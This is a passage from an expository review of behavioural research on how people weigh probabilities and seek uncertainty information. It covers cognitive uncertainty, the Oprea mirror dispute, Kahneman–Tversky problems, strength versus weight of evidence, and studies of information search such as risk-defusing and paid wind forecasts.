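Participants reported some doubt in 83% of lottery valuations and 93% of judgements about the bags. The more they doubted, the less they responded to the probabilities. When they reported no doubt, a 10-point rise in the chance of winning raised their valuation of the lottery by 7.3% of the prize on average, compared with about 4% at 50% doubt. In the task with the bags, Enke and Graeber also estimated a log-odds slope of 0.55 for people with no doubt and about 0.34 at 50% doubt, so the weight of 0.5 in the worked example is realistic.

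People who doubt their answers might differ in other ways from people who don't, so Enke and Graeber also made the same problems harder. For instance, they wrote a 10% chance as "(7×6/2 − 11)%". This raised reported doubt by 45% for lotteries and 48% for the bags, and answers moved further toward the middle, as the shrinkage account predicts. The result is good evidence against the view that each person applies a fixed distortion of probability to every decision. It doesn't show where the noise arises, which Enke and Graeber deliberately leave open. A participant could misperceive a number, be unsure of her tastes, or not know how to combine the evidence.

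Enke and Graeber estimated the default at close to 50% for beliefs and about 40% of the prize for lotteries. Research by the psychologists Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney suggests that people start by giving each outcome an equal share, so the default would be 10% with ten outcomes. Enke and Graeber got mixed results when they raised the number of outcomes from two to ten without changing the best answer. *Cognitive uncertainty*, their shorter article for general readers, illustrates the even-odds default with Barack Obama. His intelligence officers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan at between 30% and 95%, and Obama replied, "This is 50:50." He may have shrunk a confusing range toward even odds, or he may have meant that he didn't trust the figures.

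The averages could also arise if a participant works out her answer with probability w and otherwise answers at random, with random answers centred on d. Her average answer would still be a weighted average of the worked-out answer and d, although no single answer combines the two. Enke and Graeber accept both explanations. The difference matters a lot for research on how people treat uncertainty information, because people who answer at random in an online experiment may not do so when they care about the decision.

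### Lotteries with the risk taken out

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the usual distortions of probability appear even when there is no risk. His participants valued sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. Under lottery rules, the computer opened one box at random and paid out its contents. Under "mirror" rules, it opened every box, added up the contents and divided by 100, so this set paid exactly $22.50. Because a mirror carries no risk, valuing this one at any other amount is a mistake that can cost the participant money.

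Oprea looked for two well-known patterns. In the *fourfold pattern*, people overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, and do the reverse with losses. *Loss aversion* means giving losses more weight than equal gains. Among the 184 participants in the main experiment, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in mirrors tended to show them strongly in lotteries (correlation 0.62), and 75% said they had used the same or mostly similar strategies for both. Only 14% showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors.

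Oprea concluded that much of people's apparent attitude to risk is a response to complexity, meaning how laborious or difficult it is to work out what something is worth. The arithmetic didn't seem to be the obstacle, since using 4 boxes instead of 100 changed little. He suspects that many people avoid the effort of setting up the problem and go by a rough impression. He defines a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's preferences, but allows that it may still be optimal once the effort of processing information is counted. His result therefore fits both models of costly attention and models of noisy perception.

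### The dispute over the mirrors

In February 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu argued that the result came from a confusing experiment. In their reanalysis, 75% of Oprea's participants made at least one error on questions about how the boxes paid out (Wu, 2025, *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*). The median participant among the other 25% valued mirrors at or near their payout and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

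Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants in Oprea's data gave incoherent values, such as more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among people who answered every question correctly, 12.4% gave incoherent values. He also pointed out that careless answers on a scale from $0 to $25 produce the fourfold pattern without any attitude to risk. Someone who picks a value at random will usually go above $2.50 for the 10-box set and below $22.50 for the 90-box set. People who are careless with lotteries are likely to be careless with mirrors too, which could also explain the correlation.

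Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, argued that the reversal depended on using medians. Among participants who made no errors, average valuations of mirrors still departed from the true payment in the predicted direction on every task, and their correlation with lottery valuations was about as strong as before. He had also written the questions to teach the rules, letting participants answer again until they were right, and the error rate on questions about the payment rule fell by more than half as they progressed. Only 10% consistently answered as though a mirror were a lottery. He said he had never claimed that people treat mirrors and lotteries as identical.

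The point about teaching is fair, and it makes the 75% figure a poor estimate of how many people were still confused when the real tasks began. The point about averages is weaker. Oprea reports that about 75% of the departures from the true payment went in the predicted direction, but random answers would produce much the same imbalance, because someone answering at random would overvalue a mirror worth $2.50 nine times in ten and one worth $6.25 three times in four.

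The medians don't settle the question in favour of the critics, either. A careful participant can value a mirror by calculating its payout, but to value a lottery she must also decide how much the risk bothers her, which may be difficult even if she understands the rules perfectly. Oprea made this point in his original paper, where he expected that telling people the average payout would help them much more with mirrors than with lotteries.

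Later studies are split in a similar way. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reported a test in which 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25 under mirror rules, while those who ranked the two correctly gave values much closer to the true payment. Wu also ran a study of simple choices between two options, where random answering pushes results toward an even split instead of the fourfold pattern. According to Data Colada, participants took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries but not with mirrors. Oprea, however, cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which simple choices were nearly the same for lotteries and mirrors.

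The mirrors show that people can produce the fourfold pattern by valuing things badly, even with no risk involved, but not how much of the pattern in older studies, whose participants were less often incoherent, arose that way. Enke and Graeber's experiments compare easy and hard versions of the same task, so they more firmly support the narrower claim that harder problems make people less sensitive to probabilities.

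### How to tell costly attention from noise

The two accounts overlap by design. Gabaix describes his inattentive person as partly an idealised version of someone with noisy perception, because on average both respond to only a fraction of any change. Researchers therefore can't tell the accounts apart from average responses alone.

One way to tell inattention from noise is to ask the same question twice. In Gabaix's model, a person who faces the same problem again makes the same choice, however little attention she gives it, while noise makes her answers vary. When Enke and Graeber repeated problems, people who reported more doubt gave more variable answers. The correlation between doubt and variability was 0.27 for lotteries and 0.30 for the bag tasks. That favours noise, though the correlations are modest.

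Raising the stakes should also help. If the heating losses were four times as large, the manager's best attention weight would rise from 0.75 to 0.94. The shrinkage weight w does not depend on payoffs, so with a fixed amount of noise she would shrink a stated 95% to 81% whatever she stood to lose. But if she can reduce the noise by concentrating, higher stakes will also raise w, and the two accounts become almost the same. When Oprea multiplied the pay by five, the fourfold pattern weakened in both lotteries and mirrors, but those participants were also university students and had more training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of money.

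Gabaix's rule and shrinkage differ more clearly when effects are small. Under Gabaix's rule, a fact that matters too little gets zero weight, so a person should not respond to it at all until its importance crosses the cutoff. Shrinkage reduces every response in proportion and never removes one completely. A manager who ignores the spread until it could lose her several points, and then uses it fully, is behaving as Gabaix's rule predicts.

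A simpler display should help under either account, since it takes less effort to read and gives a clearer impression, so an improvement alone doesn't distinguish between them. Recording whether people open the information is more useful. The attention account naturally explains why people don't look for information, such as the range the manager never taps to see, and the noise account explains why she underweights information she has read. Neither explains misreading, such as taking the two ends of an interval for the lows on two different nights. People could still make that mistake with a quicker or clearer display of the same interval.

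## Experiments with written problems and stated risks

Kahneman and Tversky thought that people who have to judge a probability often answer an easier question instead, one whose answer doesn't depend on some of the uncertainty information. This explanation of discounting does not assume that attention takes effort or that perception is noisy. They looked for evidence in short written problems that have a known right answer.

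Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, told students about a survey of all the six-child families in a city. In 72 families the births came in the order girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl. The students had to estimate how many families had the order boy, girl, boy, boy, boy, boy. The two orders are about equally likely, so the answer is about 72. Kahneman and Tversky predicted lower estimates, because five boys and a girl don't look like a population that is half girls. Of the 92 students, 75 judged the second order less likely, and the median estimate was 30.

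Other problems in the heuristics-and-biases programme follow the same plan. Participants read a short text, the right answer follows from probability theory, and the researchers predict in advance how people's answers will differ from it. Most of the data in the 1972 paper came from about 1,500 Israeli high-school students, who each answered a few questions with at most two minutes for each.

Written problems give participants the relevant information, so these studies can't show whether people would have looked for it. Researchers also have trouble telling whether participants misread the information or underweighted it. Kahneman and Tversky (1982) themselves warned that an answer can contradict an accepted rule because the participant misunderstood the question or the researcher misinterpreted the answer.

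### How reliability drops out of a judgment

Kahneman and the psychologist Shane Frederick later discussed this kind of attribute substitution in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002). On this account, the students in the problem about families had to judge a probability but instead judged how much a sequence resembles the population or process it came from. Kahneman and Tversky called this resemblance *representativeness*.

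Judging by resemblance often gives a reasonable answer, since typical samples are usually more common than odd ones, but it ignores the amount of evidence. A sample with 60% boys resembles a half-male population equally well whether it contains 100 babies or 1,000. Someone who judges by resemblance therefore gives the same answer for both sizes, although the chance of more than 60 boys among 100 babies is about 1.8% and the chance of more than 600 among 1,000 is about one in ten billion.

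Readers neglect the reliability of a source in the same way. A character sketch sounds equally like a description of an engineer whether a careful interviewer or a casual acquaintance wrote it. The reader ignores the source's reliability without deciding that it is unimportant, because she never reaches a question that it would help her answer.

### Two hospitals

The best-known test of how people reason about sample size involves a town with two hospitals. About 45 babies are born each day in the larger one and about 15 in the smaller. Over a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies are boys, and participants say which hospital records more of them. The smaller one does, because small samples stray further from 50%. It can expect about 55 such days a year, compared with about 25 for the larger one.

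Kahneman and Tversky gave the problem to Stanford undergraduates who had no background in statistics. Of the 50 who saw this version, 28 said the two hospitals would record about the same number of days, 12 chose the larger hospital and only 10 chose the smaller. The students earned a dollar for taking part and could earn another for a correct answer.

In two companion problems, more students chose the smaller sample than the larger one, whether or not it was the right answer. One problem compared the average word length of whole pages with that of single lines, and asked which would exceed a high cutoff more often. Lines are the right answer because their averages vary more, and 21 students chose them, while 8 chose pages and 20 said there would be no difference. In the other problem, one team recorded the height of one man a day and another recorded the middle height of three men. Here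 18 students correctly chose the single man and 7 chose the team of three. Kahneman and Tversky asked other students which would fall below the cutoff more often, and the larger sample was then the right answer. More of these students still chose the smaller sample, by 15 to 10 for word length and 17 to 14 for heights. The students were therefore probably not reasoning about variability.

In another study, nine groups estimated how often samples of 10, 100 or 1,000 would give various results, such as a particular number of boys among the babies born in a day. The groups' answers did not depend on the size of the sample. Their average curve for the share of boys was about as wide as the correct curve for a sample of five.

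Researchers made a related error. Kahneman and Tversky asked psychologists at two professional meetings to imagine an experiment on 20 people with a statistically significant result, and to estimate the chance that the result would also be significant in a further group of 10. The median answer was 85%, but a realistic estimate is a little under 50%.

*Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (2021) quotes the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, who thought the value of large samples so obvious that "even the stupidest man knows" it by instinct. He may have been right that people know this, but they do not always use it in their judgements. Four vignette studies in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (2026) asked people with doctorates and lay people about scientific evidence in a legal case. Both groups rated findings from larger samples as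 more reliable, but sample size did not affect how guilty they thought the defendant was. In three of the four studies, the data were 9 to 12 times as likely if sample size had no effect on guilt ratings as if it had one. Among the people with doctorates in the first study, the ratio was only about 2, which is weak evidence. Participants noticed and understood the sample size, so they seem to have given it too little weight when judging guilt.

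In a preregistered online experiment with 623 people, researchers repeated nine problems from the 1972 paper, and eight gave the original result.

### Engineers, lawyers and a test of humour

A *base rate* is how common something is in the group that a case comes from. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told participants that psychologists had written descriptions of 100 people, all engineers or lawyers, and that the experimenters had picked a few at random. One group read that the 100 included 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other read the reverse. Both groups then saw the same descriptions and judged the chance that each man was an engineer.

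By Bayes' rule, the odds that a man is an engineer are the odds before reading the description, multiplied by how many times more likely the description is for an engineer than for a lawyer. The starting odds are 7/3 for the first group and 3/7 for the second. Whatever the description says, the first group's final odds should be (7/3)², or about 5.44, times the second's. If a description is twice as likely for an engineer as for a lawyer, the first group should answer 82% and the second 46%.

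*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) later summarised the result as essentially the same answers from both groups. The averages were about 55% and 50%, a small difference in the right direction. For one description that contained nothing to distinguish the professions, both groups put the chance that the person was an engineer at 50%. Participants who had no description used the proportions correctly. The uninformative description therefore made judgments less accurate than no description did, because it gave people something to compare with their idea of an engineer.

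An experiment in the same paper tested whether people moderate their predictions when the evidence is poor. Participants predicted students' college grades from a percentile score. One group saw scores for the grades themselves. A second saw scores on a test of mental concentration and read that these could change considerably from one sitting to the next. A third saw scores for sense of humour.

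How far a prediction should be from the average depends on how closely the score and the outcome are related. The correlation, r, measures this and runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one) when high scores go with high outcomes. If both follow bell curves, the best prediction's distance from the average, in standard deviations, is r times the score's. For a student at the 90th percentile for humour, the best prediction for grades is about the 55th percentile if the correlation is 0.1 and the 74th if it is 0.5.

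Predictions from the concentration test were almost as extreme as those from grades. The humour group's predictions were more moderate, but still too extreme. Participants had evidently matched high scores with high grades, and the warning about the test hardly affected them. Matching in this way makes the point estimate itself wrong, which is worse than giving a good estimate and forgetting the spread around it.

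The replication record for this paper is less settled than for the 1972 one. Rahal (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, describes a plan by Chan and Feldman to repeat its seven studies online with 800 participants. Earlier attempts to repeat the engineers problem gave inconsistent results, and one proposed reason is that people pay more attention to the proportions when the description was obviously picked at random. A reviewer of the plan, Naseem Dillman-Hasso, warned that online participants have a lot of practice at taking studies. The median person in a recent sample of 1,226 had completed 1,719 studies on the platform, so practice could be one explanation if the new study finds weaker effects.

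### Strength and weight

Dale Griffin and Tversky put these findings into a single scheme in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They distinguished the *strength* of evidence, which is how extreme it is, from its *weight*, which is how reliable it is. A warm reference letter is strong evidence, but it has little weight if the writer barely knows the candidate. Griffin and Tversky proposed that people start from the strength and then adjust too little for the weight.

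They tested this with coins. Slight irregularities can make a coin favour one side when someone spins it on a table. Participants imagined a coin that lands on its favoured side three times in five, without knowing which side. They saw the results of some spins and stated how confident they were that the coin favoured heads.

Before any spins, the odds on heads being the favoured side are 1 to 1. A coin that favours heads is 1.5 times as likely to land heads as one that favours tails (0.6 against 0.4), so each head multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After h heads and t tails, the odds are 1.5 to the power h − t. Five heads in a row give 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. Nineteen heads and fourteen tails also differ by five, so they give the same probability.

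To see strength and weight in the formula, let n be the number of spins. Strength is the margin as a share of the spins, (h − t)/n, and weight is n. Multiplied together they give h − t, so doubling the number of spins should affect confidence exactly as much as doubling the strength. The median answers show that it did not:

| Heads and tails | Spins | Share of heads | Correct confidence | Median answer |
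|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 5 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 and 2 | 9 | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 11 and 6 | 17 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 and 14 | 33 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

Participants' answers closely followed the share of heads, although that share alone can't determine the probability. Doubling the strength of the evidence multiplied their confidence, measured in log odds, by about 1.75, while doubling the number of spins multiplied it by only about 1.24. Either change should have doubled their confidence.

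Kahneman and Tversky found the same thing twenty years earlier with cards. One deck had five X cards for every O and the other had the reverse, and participants estimated the probability that a sample came from the first deck. A sample of eight X's and four O's favours the first deck by 625 to 1, and so does a sample of eighteen X's and fourteen O's. The median answers were about 70% and 60%, again close to the share of X's in the sample. In another problem, 86 of 115 students who had taken a statistics course thought that one person 5 feet 10 inches tall was better evidence of a male group than six people averaging 5 feet 8, although the six are better evidence.

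A person who judges this way is overconfident when evidence is extreme but limited, as with the five heads, and underconfident when it is moderate but plentiful. Underconfidence matters as much as overconfidence for uncertainty information, because a reader may doubt a small but well-established difference.

### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) found a related pattern in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. Their "strength" is how much a piece of information should change someone's beliefs, so it combines Griffin and Tversky's strength and weight. They propose that people know which way to revise their beliefs but not exactly how far, so they revise by something closer to a typical amount.

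Suppose a person has no idea which of two outcomes will happen, and typical signals are right 70% of the time. She treats each new signal's reliability as halfway, in log odds, between its true value and 70%. A signal that is right 55% of the time then raises her confidence in the outcome it indicates to about 63%, which is too high, while one that is right 95% of the time raises it to about 87%, which is too low. This resembles the models of noisy perception, except that the default is a signal of typical strength. If the default were even odds, she would underreact to both signals.

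Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones in abstract experiments, a more natural experiment, sports betting and financial markets. The evidence from betting and financial markets matters most, because people there have money at stake and learn the outcomes.

Their model can't account for the results in the coin table. All four samples carry the same total evidence, so a person who misjudged only the total would give the same answer each time. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* proposes a model that could explain both findings. In it, the strength of a signal depends on several features, such as how extreme and how large a sample is, and people adjust only partly for each. Neglecting one feature produces the pattern that Augenblick and colleagues found, but that pattern can fail to hold when people neglect several.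 On this view, people who underreact to a forecast and people who overreact may be neglecting the same feature.

### Paying to avoid a stated chance

In the problems so far, participants had to work out a probability for themselves. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee gave it to them. In one study in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), people said how much they would pay to avoid either a painful but harmless electric shock or the loss of $20. For some the chance of the bad outcome was 1%, and for others it was 99%. The median payments were:

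| Bad outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The payments to avoid the cash loss are fairly close to the average losses of 20 cents and $19.80. The payments to avoid the shock hardly vary with its probability. If people reasoned by average cost, someone who pays $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance.

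The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term *probability neglect* for this tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be while largely ignoring how likely it is. Rottenstreich and Hsee thought that outcomes which arouse strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability. In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued more broadly that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their assessment of it. The person who pays $7 treats a small chance as nearly certain, while the car park manager who takes 5 degrees at face value makes the opposite error and treats a small chance as zero.

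The evidence for this emotional effect has not held up well. Another study in the same paper offered 40 people a hypothetical choice between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50. When the prizes were certain, 35% chose the kiss, and when each had only a 1% chance, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this study with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2* and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it had a 1% chance. This is the only replication of the paper listed in an atlas by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, and it did not test the shock study.

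The closest check on the shock study used real shocks. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) first gave 37 people in a brain scanner shocks of four strengths at various stated probabilities. The participants then made 60 choices, such as between a one-in-six chance of a strong shock and a one-in-three chance of a weaker one.

Berns and colleagues fitted prospect theory's weighting curve to their data. The curve's parameter is 1 when people weight probabilities accurately, and lower values mean that they respond less to differences between middling probabilities. The median was 0.685, close to the 0.69 that Tversky and Kahneman found for hypothetical losses of money. On that curve, a 99% chance counts about 23 times as much as a 1% chance. In Rottenstreich and Hsee's study, payments were only 1.4 times as high for a 99% chance of a shock as for a 1% chance.

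The comparison is imperfect because the lowest chance of a shock in the scanner was one in six and the participants already knew what the shocks felt like. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that painful outcomes in themselves make people ignore probabilities. The $7 payment may have more to do with people imagining an unfamiliar shock and being asked about it only once.

### Very small probabilities

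Risks to life often have probabilities too small for people to grasp intuitively. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, asked people to judge the danger from a chemical plant whose accidental releases could kill people living nearby. Different groups read that the yearly chance of death was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. The three groups gave similar ratings, although the largest risk was a hundred times the smallest.

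Someone who would pay $100 a year to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 should pay about $1 to remove a risk of 1 in 10 million, so a $20 safety measure is worth buying only for the larger risk.

People distinguished the risks better when they could compare them with others, but they needed fairly detailed descriptions of other dangers, such as particular kinds of car accident, with probabilities that showed where the plant's risk lay on the scale. Hsee's explanation for results of this kind is that some quantities are hard to evaluate alone. A person can't tell whether 1 in a million is a lot, so she judges the plant by the possibility that it will kill her, which she can evaluate.

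This result apparently has no large replication comparable to *Many Labs 2*, and it rests on ratings of an imaginary plant. But it suggests a different remedy from the one for attribute substitution in the hospital problem. Participants only needed a comparison to tell whether the number was large or small, and did not have to learn a rule.

### Did the method produce the verdict?

Before the 1970s, psychologists thought better of people's statistical abilities than they did later. In a typical experiment, a participant watched an experimenter draw red and blue poker chips from one of two bags and, after each chip, revised her estimate of which bag it was. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments and concluded that people are reasonably good "intuitive statisticians". Participants usually revised their estimates in the right direction, but too little.

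*How experimental methods shaped views on human competence and rationality* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) compares the methods of more than 600 experiments from the two traditions. The earlier researchers usually let people practise, see information one piece at a time and adjust their answers after feedback. Kahneman and Tversky instead used written scenarios that asked for one or a few judgments, and most later researchers followed them. Lejarraga and Hertwig argue that the field's low opinion of human judgment comes partly from this change, since people may be poor at solving word problems about probability but fairly good at learning from experience.

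Schulze and Hertwig (2021) make a similar comparison across ages and species in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*. Infants and chimpanzees, who can't read word problems, often seem to be better statisticians than adults.

The 1972 paper contains some support for this criticism. When participants saw all the chips at once, their estimates depended on the share of red chips and not on the difference between red and blue, which is what should matter. When they saw the chips one at a time, the difference affected their estimates. Kahneman and Tversky replied that people in such experiments raise or lower their estimate by a constant amount with each chip. A person who adds five points for each red chip and subtracts five for each blue one will respond to the difference without understanding why it matters. That explanation is plausible, but even if it is right, showing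 evidence piece by piece can lead people to use information they would otherwise ignore.

Written scenarios may exaggerate people's errors, but other evidence shows that they don't create all of them. The proportion of red chips in each bag also affects how much a sample proves, and several experiments found that participants ignored it whether they saw the chips one at a time or all at once. Within the earlier tradition, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the same kind of experiment in 1971 and called Peterson and Beach's view far "too generous". Augenblick and colleagues later found systematic errors in betting and financial markets, where people get repeated feedback. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, found that strength and weight affected confidence, trading and prices in laboratory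 markets.

Learning from experience also leads to errors. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Exploring Mind*, people who only read about a vaccine's rare side effects tend to give them too much weight, while people who rely on personal experience tend to give rare harms too little, because most of them have never encountered one. The car park manager would have the same problem if she learned only from her own nights. She should salt on nights with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, but a third of runs of ten such nights contain no frost, and after a run like that she would see no reason to salt.

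The criticism is therefore strongest against the claim that people can't reason about probability. It is a weaker defence of how they use uncertainty information, which usually reaches them as a description. A patient who reads the chance of a complication before an operation is much like a participant with a written problem, since she reads it once and gets no practice. The manager gets a new forecast every evening and sees the result in the morning. She could in principle learn how often frost follows a 10% forecast, but only by keeping a record of many such nights.

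## Studies of what information people seek and avoid

Participants in written problems receive every fact they need, but the car park manager sees the range around tonight's forecast only if she taps the screen. Researchers study whether people look for uncertainty information by withholding it and recording what participants do to get it.

### Ways to record a search

Schulte-Mecklenbeck's *Tracing the Decision Maker* (2005) compares the main methods. An *information board* hides each figure in a labelled box on a screen, and the computer records which boxes the participant opens with the mouse and in what order. An eye tracker records where she looks while all the figures are visible. When two researchers gave people the same problems with both methods, people worked faster with the eye tracker, but the results were broadly the same.

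With a board, the researcher decides in advance what participants can look up, and a box labelled "probability" may prompt someone to check a figure she would not have thought of. To avoid this, the psychologist Oswald Huber and his colleagues developed *active information search*. The participant reads a short description of a situation and the options, then asks any questions she likes until she is ready to choose. The experimenter answers each question with a preprinted card, which stays on the table, and records the order of the questions.

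### How many people ask for probabilities

Huber, Wider and Huber (1997), in *Active information search and complete information presentation in naturalistic risky decision tasks*, gave 32 non-students two realistic decisions. Some received all the information at once, and others had to ask for it. Michalaszek and Sokolowska (2010), in *The relative input of payoffs and probabilities into risk judgment*, report that 22% of those who had to ask requested information about probability. Of those who received exact probabilities, fewer than 20% used the word "probability" or "likelihood" while thinking aloud. Both percentages come from small samples. If half the participants had to ask and each made both decisions, 22% is 7 of 32 decisions, and the true share could be from about 10% to 40%.

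Participants were more interested in new alternatives, in what they could do if the worst happened, and in how much control they had. Many looked for what Huber calls a *risk-defusing operator*, an extra action that removes or reduces the risk of an option they otherwise like. A traveller who hears of an infectious disease at her destination may ask whether a vaccine exists but not how many visitors fall ill.

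People do the opposite with gambles, often asking for probabilities and rarely for ways to reduce the risk. Huber and Huber (2008), in *Gambles vs. quasi-realistic scenarios*, attribute this to what people expect to be able to find out. In their first experiment, with 54 participants, people asked more questions when the text mentioned possible sources of information. A second experiment, with 36 participants, showed that people asked because they expected an answer, whether or not they expected it to be favourable.

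That explanation fits the results of a study in which 142 participants judged the riskiness of loans, investments and bets. Michalaszek and Sokolowska gave them 30 labelled boxes, half holding payoffs and half probabilities. The participants opened about 17 boxes on average and looked at roughly as many probabilities as payoffs. The 75 who worked or studied at NASA opened more boxes than the 67 Polish students, and a larger share of the boxes they opened held probabilities, but the two groups rated the risks about equally.

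Huber and Macho (2001), in *Probabilistic set-up and the search for probability information in quasi-naturalistic decision tasks*, found that people who did not ask for probabilities had not already guessed them from general knowledge. Their 72 participants each made four decisions, in business, medicine, a social matter and epidemic control. Some decided for a single case and others for many, such as 100 people. A 10% chance of harm is easier to interpret for 100 people, since about ten of them will suffer it, but participants deciding for many cases searched for probabilities no more than the others did.

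The topic of the decision mattered a great deal, but each topic had only one scenario, so the difference may come from the particular stories. Schulte-Mecklenbeck ran an online experiment with more than 360 people, using two scenarios each for business, law and medicine, all with the same structure and probabilities. Search patterns were specific to individual scenarios, and not necessarily to the topic.

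In *When Does Information about Probability Count in Choices Under Risk?* (Tyszka and Zaleskiewicz, 2006), participants again showed little interest in probabilities and asked about them even less when a scenario raised moral questions. Yet people could respond to probabilities once they had them, and they responded more when they faced a series of choices with different probabilities than when they faced only one. This agrees with Hsee's idea that a probability is hard to judge alone.

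Most of these scenarios are imaginary, so people's interest in them may not reflect what they would ask about their own lives. Schulte-Mecklenbeck describes one study of real decisions, in which researchers recorded what people asked during genetic counselling. Clients cared most about outcomes and consequences, then about ways to eliminate the risk. The only information they wanted about probabilities was "definite information stated with certainty".

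### Changing the risk instead of measuring it

People search for a risk-defusing operator mainly to escape a bad outcome. In *Evaluation-Dependent Representation in Risk Defusing*, Huber (2017) found that 83% looked for an action that would prevent or make up for a loss, while 39% looked for one that would improve the chance of a gain. Time pressure and having to justify the decision to others both make people more likely to search for such an action. Most people with enough time look first at what an option could gain them, but under time pressure most look first at what could go wrong.

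Whether this counts as discounting depends on how the remedy changes the decision. Suppose the car park manager finds a driver who will salt the ground as soon as a sensor detects frost. He charges 20 points per visit. If the sensor misses a frost, she loses the usual 100 points.

| Standard deviation | Average cost of the better choice without the driver | Driver, sensor detects every frost | Driver, sensor detects 40% of frosts |
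|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 3 degrees | 4.78 | 0.96 | 3.25 |
| 4 degrees | 8.94 | 2.11 | 7.18 |
| 5 degrees | 8.41 | 3.17 | 10.79 |
| Average | 5.69 | 1.59 | 5.41 |

With a perfect sensor she should rely on the driver every night, so the spread is of no use to her. Finding him saves her 6.37 points a night compared with never salting, while learning to read the spread saves 2.27. It therefore makes sense for a manager to ask whether anyone can come out at night before she asks about the range.

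With the weaker sensor, the spread matters again. On nights with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, she should salt in advance, which costs 8.41, because waiting for the driver costs 10.79. Knowing which nights those are is worth about 0.6 points a night on average. She also needs probabilities to judge the price of a remedy. If the driver wanted a nightly fee, she could not tell whether it was fair without some idea of how often frost occurs. Someone who asks whether insurance exists and buys it without asking how likely the loss is may be discounting uncertainty information after all.

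People do use probabilities that bear on whether a remedy will work. Kirchler, Hoelzl and Huber (2010), in *Risk-defusing in decisions by probability of detection of harm*, asked 180 people to choose between a precaution and a remedy that they would apply only if harm occurred, and that would work only if someone noticed the harm in time. Participants chose the remedy in 21% of choices when the chance of noticing the harm was 40%, in 40% when the chance was 90%, and in 64% when it was certain.

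The same participants later marked on a line how likely they thought detection was. Their marks averaged 45, 63 and 72 out of 100 when the text had stated 40%, 90% and certainty. They noticed the differences but rated the high probabilities lower than stated, as the shrinkage models predict.

Executives seem to approach risk in a similar way. The organisational researcher Zur Shapira found that most of them asked about the "worst possible outcome" or the "maximum loss". *Decision Making without Likelihood Judgment* cites his observation that they construct scenarios instead of estimating probabilities. They resemble the students and friends whom Simon tested informally, who kept trying to invent safer options. Huber argues in *Risky Decisions* (2012) that classical decision theories can't model the search for a risk-defusing operator, because they start from a fixed list of options. An experimenter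 who offers only gambles prevents people from looking for a safer option, which is what they would most naturally do, and may then record their lack of interest in the odds as a failure.

### Paying for another forecast

People also have to decide when to stop looking for information. In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues asked 192 online participants to act as electricity grid operators and decide whether to shut down a live power line that could start a wildfire if the wind rose above 50 miles per hour. Each of the 34 decisions began with a graph of one wind forecast, and participants could add up to 19 more, one click at a time. The chance that the wind would exceed 50 miles per hour was the share of the full set of 20 forecasts that did.

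When extra forecasts were free, participants looked at about five or six. They looked at more when the decision was close, with a quarter or half of the forecasts crossing the line, than when nearly all or none crossed it. When each extra forecast cost one cent, they looked at far fewer, and their decisions were worse. Some acted on the first forecast alone.

The payoffs show how much this cost them. In the version with paid forecasts, a correct decision earned 10 cents, a shutdown cost 5, and leaving the circuit on in a high wind cost 25. If p is the chance of high wind, shutting down earns 10p − 5 on average and leaving the circuit on earns 10 − 35p. The two are equal when p is one third. Over the mix of decisions in the experiment, average earnings per decision, before paying for any forecasts, would be:

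| How the participant decides | Cents per decision |
|---|---|
| Knows the chance of high wind and chooses the better action | 3.8 |
| Trusts the first forecast, chosen at random | 2.1 |
| Trusts the first forecast, always the highest | 1.5 |
| Trusts the first forecast, always the lowest | −3.2 |

When the first forecast was random, having full information was worth only about 1.8 cents more than trusting that forecast, and buying the other two cost 2 cents. Always buying both would therefore lose money on average, so it was sensible to buy only in close cases. When the first forecast was always the lowest, participants could buy the highest for one cent and learn the whole range, which could be worth up to 7 cents. Not buying was then a serious mistake, but participants were not warned that the first forecast was unusual. Of the 144 people who saw the forecasts in a fixed order, only 19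 described it correctly.

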